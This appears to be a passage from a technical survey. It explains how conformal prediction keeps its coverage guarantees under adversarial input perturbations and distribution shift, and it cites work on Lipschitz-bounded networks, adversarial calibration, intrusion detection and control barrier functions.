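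*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. As an alternative to enlarging the prediction sets, it also calculates how far the coverage of the ordinary sets could fall under attack. The resulting guarantee holds for every attack budget at once.

A developer can also calibrate on attacked pictures. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that a suitable calibration attack keeps coverage close to its target over a range of attack strengths, and that adversarial training makes the prediction sets smaller. This approach is less certain than a proven limit if real attacks are stronger than the one used for calibration or use a different method.

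Most of these methods assume small, bounded changes. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) uses something closer to a semantic search space, because it starts from the network traffic features that an attacker can control. It calculates the score from a representation that those features do not affect, so changing them cannot change the score and M is effectively zero. The guarantee is exact, but it covers only the features identified as controllable, and ignoring them may discard information that helps identify intrusions.

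Scores can also shift without an attacker, because braking changes the images that follow, and these may no longer resemble the calibration images. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same repair, but here M bounds how much a change in the controller's behaviour can raise the score.
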